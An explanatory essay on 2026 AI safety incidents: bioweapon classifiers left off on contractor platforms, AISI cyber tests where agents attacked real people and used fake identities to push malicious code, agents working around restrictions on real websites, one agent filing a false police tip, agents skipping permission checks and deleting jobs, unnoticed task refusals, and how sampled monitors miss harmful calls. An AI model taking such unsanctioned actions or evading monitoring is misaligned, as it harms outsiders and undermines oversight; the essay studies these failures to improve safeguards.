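A developer can also pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, whose safety classifiers send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. At first, users weren't notified of the switch. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic apologised for mentioning it only in the model's system card, a long technical document, and made the switch visible from 11 June 2026. Anthropic said that the switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Notifying users helps safety because those who don't know about the switch may rely on the weaker model's answer as if it came from the stronger one.

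Somebody also has to notice when a fallback happens. In one case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, described in an article carried by Webull, agents refused parts of a task, and nobody realised until a manual review three days later. Refusing may have been right, but people who think the work is complete may make decisions that depend on it.

### Eleven months without biological safeguards

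The most important exits from the starting conditions may be the ones nobody notices, since a fallback can't start without an alarm. Anthropic uses classifiers to block its models from helping people build biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

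The safety claim assumed that the classifiers covered all the relevant traffic. On these platforms, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging of anything they would have flagged. As a result, the usual sign of a broken safeguard, an unexpected change in the number of flags, was missing. Other controls also offered little protection. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

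After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
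| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It argues that meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

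The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 detecting harmful conversations.

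Anthropic had published its February risk report while the gap was still open. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the human feedback platforms. In August, it corrected that rating to "low" and wrote that the discovery had increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". This seems right, since the same kind of setting could turn off a safeguard and its logs somewhere else. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it especially worrying that such mistakes last so long and affect so many conversations.

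In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip and closed off the access within 90 minutes.

The August report also raised Anthropic's current rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a separate change from the correction of February's weapons rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments on misalignment probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them.

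### Cyber tests that reached real people

One of those incidents occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

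AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would use the internet only as intended for their task, so it did not explicitly tell them to leave outsiders alone. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits, but they can't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

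The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual data leaving a test machine until the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. This did not remove what the agents had already posted or sent, so AISI had to work with the code-hosting company GitHub to remove it and notify the people affected.

Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. This proportion, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves under these conditions. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the usual sampling formulas do not apply. The behaviour also came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

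In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which looks at why Mythos 5 acted as it did. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So an explicit warning alone probably would not have been enough. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell how much safer they would be in real use.

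Anthropic found similar problems in its own evaluations. It began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and found three cases in which models had attacked real systems. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. thezvi counts 141,006 occasions during these evaluations when a model had unintended access to the open internet. The basic condition that failed was the separation between the test environment and the outside world.

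Mythos 5 had some chance to detect this itself. In one case it correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of such biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause, although it found that the problem had decreased across its production models over time. A safeguard that relies on the model to recognise when it has left the test can therefore fail when it is needed.

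### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on further cases. In these, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The assumed condition was that an agent with internet access would stop when it met a restriction, but in most of the cases Claude worked around it. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

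In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But about two months passed before Anthropic detected the action and told the police, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) and other press reports. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In a live investigation, a false lead could waste a lot of work in two months.

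Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This works whether or not the model recognises a restriction or a test. But evaluations without internet access reveal less about how models behave when they have it, which is why AISI had allowed it. AISI now plans to control which outside systems its agents can reach, and to monitor tests as they run so it can block out-of-scope actions.

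### How much a sampled monitor can catch

Real-time monitoring can help only with the activity it covers. ai.rud.is describes the rates at which Anthropic's automated monitors checked different kinds of internal traffic after the event. They checked every output of one common kind, but only a small sample of some others. If a monitor checks each call independently with probability *p*, and recognises every harmful call that it checks, the chance that it catches at least one of *n* harmful calls is

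1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to four of the reported rates.

| Kind of traffic | Share checked | Chance of catching 10 harmful calls | Chance of catching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
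| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, an agent would have to make about 350 harmful calls before the monitor had an even chance of checking one. The chance of detecting one could be lower, because the monitor may not recognise a harmful call when it checks it. If the system samples whole tasks instead of single calls, a long harmful task is no more likely to be checked than a short one. Sampling can still reveal a widespread pattern of bad behaviour, but it is a poor safeguard against one agent that can do serious damage in a few steps.

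Some activity was not monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these agents deleted many jobs. People discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

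Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) describes changes that address both detection and delay. During high-risk tests, if a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This monitoring can show that a safety claim no longer holds, but if the harm takes minutes and the check comes days later, only a control that acts beforehand can prevent it.
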